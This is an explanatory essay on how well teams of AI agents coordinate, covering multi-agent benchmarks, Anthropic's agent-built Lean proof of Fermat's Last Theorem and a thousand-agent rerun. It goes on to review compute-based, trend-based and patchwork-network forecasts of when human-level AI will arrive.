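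Independent teams had an error amplification factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for centralized teams. These figures are estimates, from the agents' logs, of the extra work that coordination failures caused, so they do not mean that independent teams made 17 times as many mistakes. Measured by tasks failed, the amplification was only about 1.1 to 1.3. Average success rates give a similar figure of 1.18 for independent teams, which failed 63.0% of the time, compared with 53.4% for single agents.

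It is also unclear what the larger figure means for agents that never communicate, because they have no coordination to fail. Kim and colleagues put the rate of coordination failures in independent teams at zero. Error amplification did not by itself significantly predict success once they accounted for other measures.

Single agents failed to use something they had already established at a rate of 15.8–25.2%. The rate was 8.3% for centralized teams, apparently because the orchestrator noticed what was missing when it combined the pieces, and 24.1% for independent teams. More communication did not always improve coordination. Hybrid teams had the most elaborate communication, but their agents misread messages, clashed over assignments or lost track of one another's progress at a rate of 12.4%, compared with 1.8% for centralized teams.

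### When a single agent is good enough

Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tends to reduce performance when a single agent already succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This is plausible, since a good agent leaves fewer mistakes for others to correct, while the overhead of messages stays the same. On the software and command-line tasks, the rule was right in 15 of 16 cases (94%). But on the office tasks, decentralized teams slightly improved on a single agent's 62.9%, so the rule isn't universal.

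The threshold is much less certain than it appears. It is one coefficient in a statistical model divided by another, and the first, the effect of team size, was 0.040 with a 95% confidence interval from −0.074 to 0.155, so the effect could be positive or negative.

Results from the same set of tasks also tend to resemble one another. After accounting for this, Kim and colleagues could no longer confirm that teams help less where single agents do well. The coefficient that remained significant shows only that success rates are higher on tasks where single agents do well. The researchers treat this as support for their saturation effect, but it would be true even if adding agents helped equally everywhere.

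The full statistical model accounts for 37% of the variance in success among configurations the researchers had held back for testing, or 41% with a different measure of the AI models' ability. A much simpler version that used only the AI model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents accounted for 36%. The detailed measures of coordination therefore added very little.

The researchers used those measures in a way that made a small effect likely, so this result is weaker evidence against the importance of coordination than it seems. They gave each arrangement one value for each measure, whatever the task. A centralized team therefore had the same "efficiency" on the financial tasks, where it did very well, as on the planning tasks, where it did badly. Such fixed values can't capture how well a team's coordination suits a particular task. The model was better at ranking the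 arrangements than at predicting exact scores. It identified the best arrangement for 87% of held-back configurations, compared with 20% for guessing and 54% for a model based only on ability.

Larger teams also spent more of their effort on talk. Kim and colleagues fitted the total number of turns to the number of agents, $n$:

$$T = 2.72 \times (n+0.5)^{1.724}.$$

The formula predicts about 157 turns for ten agents, while a single agent took 7.2. In a separate experiment with up to nine agents, teams of Gemini 2.0 Flash agents performed better as team size increased to seven, then worse beyond that. Kim and colleagues conclude that with a fixed token budget, each agent has too little left for reasoning once a team has more than three or four members. This conclusion depends on the budget being fixed. If 1,000 agents had to divide 4,800 tokens, each would get fewer than five.

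### Bigger budgets and stronger models

Companies that use teams of agents usually let them use more tokens. The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents* describes a 2025 system in which Claude Opus 4 led several copies of the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. In Anthropic's internal tests, this team did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone. But token use explained about 80% of the differences in performance, and such teams used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat.

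Much of the team's advantage may therefore have come from extra computation. A team still helps, because a single agent can't easily spend 15 times as many tokens on useful searching. It has to read one source after another, and its memory eventually fills up. But the comparison can't separate the benefit of working together from the benefit of doing more work.

It is also unclear which member of a team most needs to be good. In Kim and colleagues' web research tests, strong workers mattered more than a strong orchestrator. With Anthropic's models, strong workers under a weak orchestrator even outscored a team of all strong agents, 42% to 32%, but this odd result did not recur with OpenAI's or Google's models.

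The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost* reports on the reverse arrangement, in which the expensive Claude Fable 5 planned the work and cheaper Sonnet 5 agents carried it out. On a similar web research test, this team reached 96% of Fable 5's performance at 46% of the cost. The cheaper models may by then have been good enough at individual searches that better workers would have added little. Delegation saved money in this test but didn't create a new ability, since the team did slightly worse than its best member working alone.

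### A proof in 29,500 pieces

Anthropic's translation of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean was a much larger task, and its agents had a much larger budget. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. According to Anthropic, several early attempts failed. The agents had some success at first but quickly lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. These attempts supplied about 7% of the lines in the finished proof, excluding routine code.

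The project succeeded after the researchers moved it to Prove2Me, a platform that Tianyi Peng and his collaborators at Columbia University designed for formalizing mathematics. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia lab behind the platform, describes its central idea as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs.

Suppose theorem A follows from B and C, and C follows from D and E. The platform records these links and which statements have proofs. If B is proved, an agent can see that D and E still need work without reading the rest of the project. If D is too hard, the agent can split it into smaller statements for others to take. Each statement also has a description in ordinary language, so an agent can search for an existing result instead of proving it again.

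The graph thus gave the agents the shared, external memory they had lacked. Without it, a model that works for days can't keep track of the whole project, and dozens of models that each hold information about a different part can't easily coordinate what to do next.

With this platform, dozens of agents finished in 11 days and produced about six billion tokens. They proved 30,300 theorems and used 29,500 of them in the final proof. Less than 3% went unused, which is remarkably little for such a large team, although some of the theorems they used may have been unnecessary or longer than needed.

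Checking mattered as much as the division of labour. If each of 29,500 theorems had a 99.9% chance of being right, and nobody checked any of them, the chance that all were right would be

$$0.999^{29{,}500} \approx 1.5 \times 10^{-13}.$$

Lean checks each proof separately, so a mistake loses the team one theorem instead of the whole project. Each checked theorem is a stable unit, like the ones Simon's watchmaker Hora built, and the agents could use it without knowing who had proved it or how. Most teams have no such checker. The orchestrators in Kim and colleagues' experiments had to judge other agents' work with a language model that could itself be wrong.

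Proofs are also unusually easy to divide because an agent can use a statement before anyone has proved it. Once the team agrees that A follows from B and C, one agent can prove that step while others prove B and C. In *Minecraft*, by contrast, an agent waiting for diorite can't build with it until another agent has found it. Prove2Me took advantage of this property of proofs by keeping statements and proofs in separate files, so agents could work in parallel without editing the same text.

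Mathematicians had already divided up much of the work. The agents followed a simplified version of Andrew Wiles's proof, so the large results leading to the theorem were known from the start. In The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, a mathematician with a five-year grant to do the same translation says we learn nothing about mathematics from the result. It is still some evidence about coordination, but only for a task whose main parts people had identified in advance.

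The failed attempts and the successful one had the same goal, so the contrast between them is good evidence that a shared record helps. But this wasn't a controlled experiment. Prove2Me also made Lean run faster, and the successful run could reuse work from the failures. Peng occasionally told the agents what to prioritize, such as finishing one of Barry Mazur's theorems soon. Anthropic doesn't say whether the failed attempts used the same model.

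A shared record can also be code instead of a graph of theorems. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes 16 agents that worked on the same code without active supervision. Over nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of $20,000, they wrote a 100,000-line compiler, a program that turns C code into processor instructions. It can build version 6.9 of the Linux operating system for three kinds of processor. A computer can test much of this work, as it can check a proof, and each agent can start from what the others have written.

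### A thousand agents

In November 2026, Anthropic described a second Fermat experiment, this time without Prove2Me or a researcher to steer the work. The company made one agent the lead and the other 999 its helpers (Martin, 2026, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*). It told the lead to split up the problem and assign the parts, and told the helpers to expect work from the lead and ask about unclear tasks. It gave no other advice on how to organize the team.

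Each agent had its own small virtual computer, because earlier teams had overwhelmed a single shared machine. More than half of the runs with 100 agents had to stop or restart when the memory, disk or processor reached its limit. All the agents could also read and write a shared database, and a program checked every proof they submitted to a shared code repository.

*Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026), an article on a Russian technology site, describes how 1,000 AI agents reconstructed a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. In the first ten minutes, the lead created five database tables, for assignments, plans, notes, subtasks and finished work. It then assigned 16 or 17 helpers to each of the 60 statements the team had to prove. After about 27 minutes, the team had proved three. The lead postponed 47 that the helpers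 considered too hard for the time available and moved almost everyone to the other ten, which took about 70 minutes. When the team returned to the harder statements, the helpers increasingly created their own subtasks and took new ones without waiting for orders. The hardest part was the Langlands–Tunnell theorem, on which Wiles's proof relies. One agent had put the chance of finishing it below 1%. The lead assigned about 750 helpers to it, and they built a tree of 2,418 subtasks up to ten levels deep. They finished it 28.4 hours into the run, and Lean confirmed the whole proof 18 minutes later.

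This was coordination in the full sense, and the lead corrected its own poor first plan. That plan divided the helpers evenly, sixteen to a statement, which would have left hundreds of them stuck on problems they couldn't yet solve while easier ones waited.

The postponement also shows why the lead needed information from the helpers. It could not know in advance which statements would be hard, and 999 agents working separately could not have known that others were free to help. The lead also did not control every detail. Once the tables existed, helpers could find work by reading them, so the lead did not have to answer a thousand agents one at a time. Kim and colleagues' formula for turns came from teams that mostly communicated by messages, so it may not apply to teams that mainly use a shared record.

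The second run was over nine times as fast as the first and produced a much shorter proof, but several things had changed at once.

| | First successful run | Thousand-agent run |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Agents | dozens | 1,000 |
| Model | internal model, roughly comparable to Fable 5.1 | early version of Fable 5.2 |
| Tokens produced | about 6 billion | about 2 billion |
| Length of proof | 13 million lines | about 1.9 million lines |
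| Shared record | Prove2Me's graph | database that the lead organized |
| Direction during the run | occasional instructions from a researcher | 19 automatic reminders of the time left |

The newer model may have been better at mathematics. It also started with material from the first proof, including the definitions it needed and 47 proved lemmas (smaller results on the way to a theorem). Anthropic had listed 59 intermediate results as milestones, so the team did not have to find the main stages of the proof itself. Any of these could explain part of the saving in time and tokens, so the experiment doesn't show that 1,000 agents are more efficient than dozens, or that the lead's tables worked better than Prove2Me.

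It does show that a team this large can work together for more than a day without becoming a confused crowd like the early attempts. Size alone can't explain that, since the early teams failed from poor organization, not from having too few members. Every helper could already write difficult proofs, and a thousand agents without that ability would have produced little work to coordinate. The result therefore doesn't show intelligence arising from simple parts, which matters for the idea that general intelligence might arise from a network of agents.

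The earlier agents needed a coordination system that researchers had designed for mathematics. In its first ten minutes, the newer model's lead agent built a simpler one from an ordinary database, presumably with skills it had learned in training. This favours the scaling view over Chang's, although people still chose the hierarchy, supplied the database and had Lean check every result. Anthropic could measure how much the shared record contributed by giving the same model the same lemmas and number of tokens, but letting the helpers communicate only with the lead.

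## Forecasts of human-level AI

If training can teach agents to organize themselves, the arrival of human-level AI depends mainly on how much training companies can afford. If coordination needs a separate discovery, the date also depends on when somebody makes it, which is much harder to predict. Most long-range forecasts have estimated how much computing a human-level machine would need, then extrapolated from how much people can buy now.

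Suppose the available amount $C$ doubles every $T$ years, and the machine needs an amount $R$. The wait is then

$$t = T\log_2\frac{R}{C}.$$

A machine that needs 1,000 times today's computing is about ten doublings away, because $2^{10}$ is 1,024. Forecasters usually take the doubling time, $T$, from decades of price data. They have to guess $R$, the ratio of required to current computing, and most have based the guess on the human brain.

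### Memories and retinas

Hillis estimated $R$ in 1988 from how much people can remember. In experiments with random syllables, people memorize at most about one "chunk" per second, and a chunk holds less than 100 bits. A person who learned at that rate for 16 hours a day until the age of twenty, and forgot nothing, would know less than 50 billion bits. Hillis knew of no evidence that anyone sustains a learning rate of more than a few bits per second, so he guessed that an intelligent machine would need 10<sup>9</sup> bits of storage, give or take a factor of 100.

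Hillis also guessed that thinking uses a large fraction of a person's knowledge several times per second. With some allowance for inefficient storage, this means reading about 10<sup>11</sup> bits per second, which his Connection Machine could already do. By this estimate alone, the hardware for human-level AI existed in 1988. Hillis gave no date for human-level AI because he thought the main obstacle was a lack of understanding.

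Hillis's storage figure now looks low. At one byte each, the 671 billion parameters of DeepSeek's V3 take up about 5 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits, 50 times the top of his range. The comparison is a little unfair to him, since a language model stores far more facts than any person and he was estimating the minimum. But he used the number of synapses only to set an upper limit. If he had based his estimate on it, at one bit per synapse, he would have arrived at 10<sup>15</sup> bits, a million times his central guess.

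The roboticist Hans Moravec started from the eye. According to Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, a retina detects about a million edges and movements ten times per second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching a retina takes

$$10^6 \times 10 \times 100 = 10^9$$

instructions per second. The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, which gives 10<sup>14</sup> for the whole brain. Moravec expected $1,000 computers to reach this in the 2020s.

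Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, the machine that beat Garry Kasparov at chess. Its chips did the equivalent of about 3 × 10<sup>12</sup> instructions per second, a thirtieth of his estimate for a person. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov's brain was one-thirtieth efficient at chess, which would explain why the two were so evenly matched. But he gave no independent evidence for that efficiency, so the check is almost circular. Deep Blue also shows what the count leaves out, because it had 3% of a brain's computing power by Moravec's measure and could only play chess.

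Scaling by volume also assumes that a cubic centimetre of cerebellum contributes as much as one of cortex, and other ways of scaling gave different estimates. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that he first got 10<sup>12</sup> operations per second by counting switching operations, then 10<sup>13</sup> by scaling up the retina figure by the number of neurons. In 1974 he thought a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could build the computer in about ten years, but by the end of the 1970s he expected a supercomputer to need about 20 years, even with the effort that weapons laboratories put into their machines.

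Moravec's hardware forecast has held up well. Nvidia's RTX 3080, a $699 graphics card from 2020, exceeds 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second on the low-precision arithmetic that neural networks use. The card can't think without a trained network, and Moravec did not expect ability to follow immediately from hardware. His later article *Rise of the Robots* predicted that machines of this power would start to rival human intelligence by 2050. His 1998 paper also predicted that big computers "at the factory", perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own, would learn from large sets of examples and pass the results on to many robots. Companies now make language models in much this way.

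### Kurzweil's two dates

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the best-known forecast of this kind in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). In Forbes' *Long Live AI* (2005), he put the equivalent of a human brain at 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second, 100 times Moravec's figure, and expected that much computing power to cost $1,000 by around 2020. He added that the controversy was now about algorithms. An article in Scientific American (2008) gives separate dates for hardware and software, with the hardware ready by about 2020 and the software largely worked out by 2029.

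Kurzweil's third date, 2045, is for the "singularity", when Computerwoche has him expecting technical progress too fast for unenhanced people to follow. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the argument. In the early 2030s, $1,000 would buy about 10<sup>17</sup> calculations per second. The world already spent over $10<sup>11</sup> a year on computing, which at that price would buy

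$$\frac{10^{11}}{10^{3}} \times 10^{17} = 10^{25}$$

calculations per second, or a billion brains by Kurzweil's count. He then had to guess how much machine intelligence it would take to transform society. The number of brains does not determine this, because a billion brains that can't work together would transform very little.

Hardware improved more slowly than Kurzweil forecast. The RTX 3080 performs about 3 × 10<sup>13</sup> ordinary arithmetic operations per second, less than 1/300 of what he expected $1,000 to buy in 2020. Yet his date of 2029 for human-level AI looks much more plausible now than when he chose it. The price of a home computer mattered little because companies spent billions of dollars on data centres. Human-level AI in 2029 would therefore only weakly support Kurzweil's method, since one of its main numbers was wrong.

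### Cotra's biological anchors

Moravec and Kurzweil estimated the computing power needed to run a mind, whereas Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated how much was needed to train one. In a 2020 report, she forecast when companies could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This target differs from human-level AI, although a system that could do nearly all intellectual work would probably meet it.

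Cotra weighted several estimates, called biological anchors. One group assumed a network about as powerful as the brain, and the amount of training depended on whether the network had to learn to plan over seconds, hours or years. Another anchor counted all the computation animals' nervous systems did during evolution. According to *Biological Anchors*, an essay on her report, she gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

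In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) raised her estimated probability of transformative AI to 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, and moved her median to about 2040. She had adopted a less demanding definition of transformative AI, thought that training on short tasks might be enough, and had seen faster progress than she expected.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from early 2026, traces most of the error in Cotra's original report to one number, the growth rate of effective computing power. Effective computing power is the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Cotra's assumptions implied that it would grow 3.6-fold per year, but later data put the growth at 10.7-fold. Computing itself grew 3.6-fold per year, and algorithms became three times as efficient each year, while Cotra had expected them to improve by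 only about 30%. She had relied mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the computing needed to match a 2012 network halved every 16 months, and she lowered that rate because she thought a transformative system would be harder to improve.

The retrospective describes the gap to be crossed as about twelve orders of magnitude. At the two growth rates, crossing it takes

$$\frac{12}{\log_{10}3.6} \approx 21.6 \text{ years} \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{12}{\log_{10}10.7} \approx 11.7 \text{ years}.$$

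Counting from 2020, the dates are about 2042 and 2032. Similarly, when John Crox put the later data into an updated version of Tom Davidson's model, its median moved from 2043 to 2030.

The choice of anchor mattered much less. A forecast using only the human brain, with planning over hours to days, would have given almost the same date as the full weighted set. The largest error was underestimating how quickly people would find better ways to use the same amount of computing. Those improvements include better architectures and training methods, so part of the error in the most careful of the counts was about organization.

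| Forecast | Computing or storage needed | Date for the hardware | Date for the AI | Standing in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hillis, 1988 | 10<sup>9</sup> bits, read at 10<sup>11</sup> bits per second | already available | none | storage far below that of current models |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10<sup>14</sup> instructions per second | 2020s, for $1,000 | by 2050, in a later article | hardware on time |
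| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second | about 2020, for $1,000 | 2029 | hardware late, 2029 plausible |
| Cotra, 2020 | weighted range of training totals | same as for the AI | 50% by 2052 | growth rate much too low |
| Cotra, 2022 | lower totals, lower bar | same as for the AI | 50% by about 2040 | probably still too late |

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argued that the date depends on how much computing people can buy, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing a mind takes at each level of knowledge. The first follows a steady trend, but nobody had charted the other two, and not knowing either is enough to ruin the forecast.

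Yudkowsky also thinks that the reasoning behind resource comparisons would justify absurd forecasts. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects human-level AI to arrive as soon as engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because people know that brains and chips use energy in very different ways. He argues that they use computation just as differently. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times per second, so a brain has to do many things at once, whereas a chip can do a billion steps per second, one after another. A skilled designer could therefore build a mind that uses fewer operations than a brain, while an unskilled one might need vastly more.

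In the essay, an imaginary Moravec answers that evolution had no foresight, so engineers with as much computing power as a brain should be able to arrange it to produce intelligence. Yudkowsky replies that, if so, supercomputers should already match a spider's sight and agility. This is a good reply, because when IBM ran its simulation on the scale of a cat's cortex, nobody could yet simulate a fruit fly reacting to sugar water.

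The imaginary Moravec gives a better answer, that his estimate is unlikely to be wrong by more than a factor of 1,000, which is only ten years of hardware progress. Cotra defends her estimate differently, as a rough upper limit. By the time someone can afford to train a brain-sized network by brute force, somebody will probably have succeeded by that method or found a cheaper one. Yudkowsky objected that brute force might not work at all. He suspected that a scaled-up GPT would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3.

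He was wrong about that, because larger models with more training went far beyond GPT-3, and the retrospective finds no change since 2020 big enough to count as the new paradigm he expected. But he was right that a forecast of the 2050s was too late. He had also identified the term that made Cotra's forecast wrong, the amount of computing needed at a given level of knowledge, although researchers did later measure how fast it was falling.

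### What poor organization costs

The imaginary Moravec's ten years can be derived from the first formula. If a poorly organized machine needs $k$ times as much computing as a well-organized one, the wait becomes

$$T\log_2\frac{kR}{C} = T\log_2\frac{R}{C} + T\log_2 k.$$

The delay is $T\log_2 k$, however much computing the well-organized machine would have needed. The table gives the delay in years.

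| Extra computing needed ($k$) | One doubling a year | Two doublings a year | 10.7-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.3 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 times | 10 | 5 | 2.9 |
| 1,000,000 times | 20 | 10 | 5.8 |

If computing power keeps doubling, even very poor organization would delay human-level AI by only a few years. This is the best argument for basing forecasts on the amount of computing power, and it explains why Moravec was not much troubled by the changes in his estimates.

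The argument assumes that more computing can make up for poor organization. Sometimes it can, as when a larger Transformer makes up for a slightly worse shape. But a one-layer Transformer has to be exponentially larger than a two-layer one to continue repeated phrases. If the required increase in computing, $k$, doubles with each unit of task length, each unit adds one doubling time, $T$, to the delay. If computing doubles every year, the ability to do a task 100 units longer would come a century later. A network with a fixed-size memory can't look up exact entries in a long directory however much computing is added elsewhere, so $k$ is in effect infinite.

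In such cases progress has to wait for a better design. John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser and one of the founders of AI, thought this was the situation in the 1970s. According to Moravec, he believed that existing computers were already powerful enough and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs, which he jokingly put at "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". If McCarthy was right, the date is the later of two dates:

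$$t_{\text{AI}} = \max(t_{\text{computing}},\, t_{\text{discovery}}).$$

A count can supply only $t_{\text{computing}}$, so it gives the earliest date at which human-level AI could arrive. Even that date assumes the count matches the computing needed by the best design people will find. If Yudkowsky is right that a skilled designer could use less computing than a brain, a forecast based on the brain's computing could be too late.

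If training supplies the coordination, $k$ is finite and falls as training improves. Suppose it halves every $h$ years. The two kinds of progress then add up:

$$t = \frac{\log_2(kR/C)}{1/T + 1/h}.$$

In the later data on Cotra's forecast, computing doubles about 1.85 times a year and the amount needed halves about 1.58 times a year. Combined, these equal about 3.4 doublings a year, or 10.7-fold annual growth. Counts do much better under this assumption, but only if the forecaster also measures $h$.

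A forecaster who is unsure which view is right can combine them. Suppose the computing will be ready at the end of 2030, and there is a 50% chance that training will supply the coordination. Otherwise, human-level AI needs a discovery that has a 5% chance of happening each year, starting in 2027. The chance of that discovery by the end of 2030 is $1-0.95^4$, or 19%, and by the end of 2040 it is 51%. The chance of human-level AI is therefore

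$$0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.19 \approx 59\%$$

by the end of 2030 and about 76% by the end of 2040. Someone certain that training is enough would give 100% for both dates, and someone certain that a discovery is needed would give 19% and 51%. These inputs are invented, but they show that two people can agree completely about hardware and still disagree by a decade or more.

### A network of narrower agents

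All these forecasts are about when one machine will have enough computing power. Nenad Tomašev and his colleagues at Google DeepMind think a single machine may be the wrong thing to forecast. *Distributional AGI Safety*, their December 2025 paper on patchwork AGI, proposes that the first system able to do any task people routinely do might be a network of agents rather than a single agent. An agent that couldn't do a job would pass it to one that could, or split it into parts for several others.

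An earlier form of this idea is Eric Drexler's 2019 model, Comprehensive AI Services. According to Tomašev and his colleagues, Drexler argued that superintelligent abilities are more likely to come from coordinating many services, each limited to its own tasks, than from one all-purpose agent. On this view, an AI system could become very capable overall without any component having a general mind.

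Tomašev and his colleagues give an economic reason to expect this. The most capable models are expensive, and most tasks don't need them, so businesses often choose cheaper ones that are good enough. This creates demand for specialized models and for software that sends each task to the right one. Under this hypothesis, when human-level AI arrives depends on how easily agents can find, understand and pay one another.

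Shared protocols matter because they save connections. If 1,000 agents each need a custom link to every other agent, somebody has to build

$$\frac{1000 \times 999}{2} = 499{,}500$$

links. With one shared protocol, each agent needs only one connection, 1,000 in total. The Model Context Protocol, which links models to tools and data, and Agent2Agent, which lets agents communicate, are early standards of this kind. *Distributional AGI Safety* suggests that their spread may matter as much as improvements in the agents themselves.

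Transaction costs could make the change sudden. Suppose handing a task to a specialist saves a company 40 cents but arranging the handover costs 50, so no company does it. If a new standard cuts the cost to 30 cents, every company in this position has a reason to start at once. But electricity and information technology took a long time to yield benefits, because firms first had to reorganize around them. If agents follow the same pattern, the network could stay sparse for years after the agents are good enough.

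The change could also come from a better orchestrator that assigned tasks more skilfully to existing agents. Either way, there might be no clear moment when AGI arrived. Tomašev and his colleagues recommend watching for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information, and for groups that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve alone, across enough fields to count as general. They would still count a network as patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if it hired people for narrow jobs but set its own goals and did its own coordinating.

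The hypothesis doesn't include a date, and one can't be calculated from the formula for computing. It also depends on a patchwork becoming general before any single model does. Tomašev and his colleagues start from the observation that individual models are excellent at some hard problems and poor at some easy ones. The faster single models improve where they are weak, the less likely a patchwork is to become general first. A network does not automatically have the advantage, since coordinated teams in Kim and colleagues' experiments were no better on average than a single agent. However, those teams were copies of one model and had small budgets.

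### A threshold that single-agent tests miss

Maximilian Puelma Touzel, a researcher at the Mila institute in Montreal, published a mathematical model of such a transition in September 2026. In *Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine*, pairs of agents repeatedly play a game in which each can "Go" or "Defer". If both Go, each loses 1 point. If both Defer, each gets 3. If one Goes and the other Defers, they get 6 and 2. Agents that choose at random, half the time each way, average

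$$\frac{-1+3+6+2}{4} = 2.5$$

points. If they always take opposite roles, they average 4. To do this without a boss, they need some signal of who should Go.

In the model, the signal comes from reputation. Each agent builds up a record of its past choices, and its partner sees a noisy version of that record. Agents that have often chosen Go are more likely to choose it again, which makes their records clearer. At first, random choices blur the differences between records faster than the agents reinforce them. Whether roles last depends on a loop gain, which is roughly

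$$\Lambda = \text{persistence of records} \times \text{agents' ability} \times \text{clarity of the signal} \times \text{strength of the roles}.$$

If $\Lambda$ is below 1, differences between agents fade. If it is above 1, they grow until the population splits into stable roles, such as planners and workers.

The agents' ability is only one factor in this product. Suppose a platform pairs its agents at random and has a loop gain of 0.6. If it instead pairs the highest-standing agents with the lowest-standing ones, the gain doubles to 1.2. The population crosses the threshold even though each agent's ability is unchanged, so testing the agents one at a time would give the same scores before and after the change.

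Coordination can't fully replace ability. The model has a "cognitive floor", below which agents read the signals too poorly for even the best pairing to sustain roles. Puelma Touzel says informally that crude agents can maintain a coder and a reviewer but not an organization.

An evaluator could see the transition coming by looking at the whole population. Below the threshold, the spread of the agents' records along a given role is proportional to

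$$\frac{1}{1-\Lambda}.$$

It is twice its minimum when $\Lambda$ is 0.5 and ten times its minimum when $\Lambda$ is 0.9. The evaluator needs the platform's internal data, which the operator has little incentive to share. If many roles have almost the same threshold, they can appear together, leaving little time to react.

The model gives good reason to test groups as well as individuals, but it is weak evidence that patchwork AGI will happen. Its agents choose between two actions and never solve a new problem. Puelma Touzel equates the phase in which roles are stable with the collective in Tomašev's hypothesis, but an organization can divide roles very well and still be unable to do most kinds of work. The model also leaves out cases in which agents do better by agreeing than by taking different roles.

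### Following the measured trend

Another way to forecast is to measure what AI can do and extrapolate the trend, without assuming anything about brains, architecture or coordination. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, introduced the most influential measure, the 50% time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model with a 50% time horizon of one hour completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

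In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* reported that horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. The wait for a longer horizon follows the same formula as before, with hours in place of computing. The table starts from 27 hours in November 2026 and compares the new doubling time with METR's earlier estimate of seven months.

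| Task length | Doublings needed | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 2.6 | autumn 2027 | summer 2028 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 6.2 | autumn 2028 | summer 2030 |

Forecast dates are later when the standard of reliability is higher. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) used a target of 80% success on month-long tasks. With doublings every 170 days, that target was four years away, or about 8.6 doublings. With doublings every 3.6 months, it would take a little over two and a half years.

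These forecasts avoid the problem of estimating $k$, because better organization shows up in the horizon whatever its source. Suppose a model makes fatal mistakes at a constant rate of $r$ per hour. The task length at which it succeeds half the time is

$$H = \frac{\ln 2}{r}.$$

If a model makes one fatal mistake every ten hours, its horizon is about 7 hours. If it learns to catch and repair nine out of ten of those mistakes, its horizon rises to about 69 hours, even though it is no better at any single step. Real mistakes are less regular, but learning to check its own work could lengthen a model's horizon much faster than its other skills improve.

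Something like this may have happened around 2024, when companies began to train models to reason at length. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from 2026, estimates that horizons grew about threefold a year before then and tenfold a year afterwards. The writer expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once this kind of training took up a sizable share of computing budgets, but still put the median wait for human-level AI at about three years. METR's November figure, a doubling every 3.6 months, equals tenfold growth a year, so it shows no slowdown yet. The change in 2024 also illustrates the main weakness of trends, which is that they cannot be used to predict when the growth rate will change.

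The measure is open to dispute. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI progress, unlike temperature, has no scale with equal steps. Going from one hour to two may be a much larger or smaller advance than going from one month to two, so a straight line on the graph need not mean steady progress in ability. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that people often share the graph to suggest that AI will soon replace many knowledge workers, although the tasks come from software engineering. Software is unusually easy to test. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* includes both a breakthrough in mathematics and AI's continuing difficulty in running a business in its evidence.

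The AI Futures Project uses the trend in METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective computing an "automated coder" would need. It defines this as an AI that the leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers, a narrower target than human-level AI. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that one of the project's forecasters moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months. Cotra, who now works at METR, made predictions for 2026 in January, and *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) reports that those for software engineering soon felt much too conservative to her.

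Forecasts that rest on a single growth rate can be far off. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra's 2020 report gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecast made in early 2026. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, thought the report's model was overconfident because it treated core numbers, such as the rate at which algorithms improve, as fixed values instead of ranges that could change over time. A trend line with one doubling time has the same weakness. For tasks that take a working year, assuming a doubling every 3.6 months instead of every seven makes the predicted date almost two years earlier.
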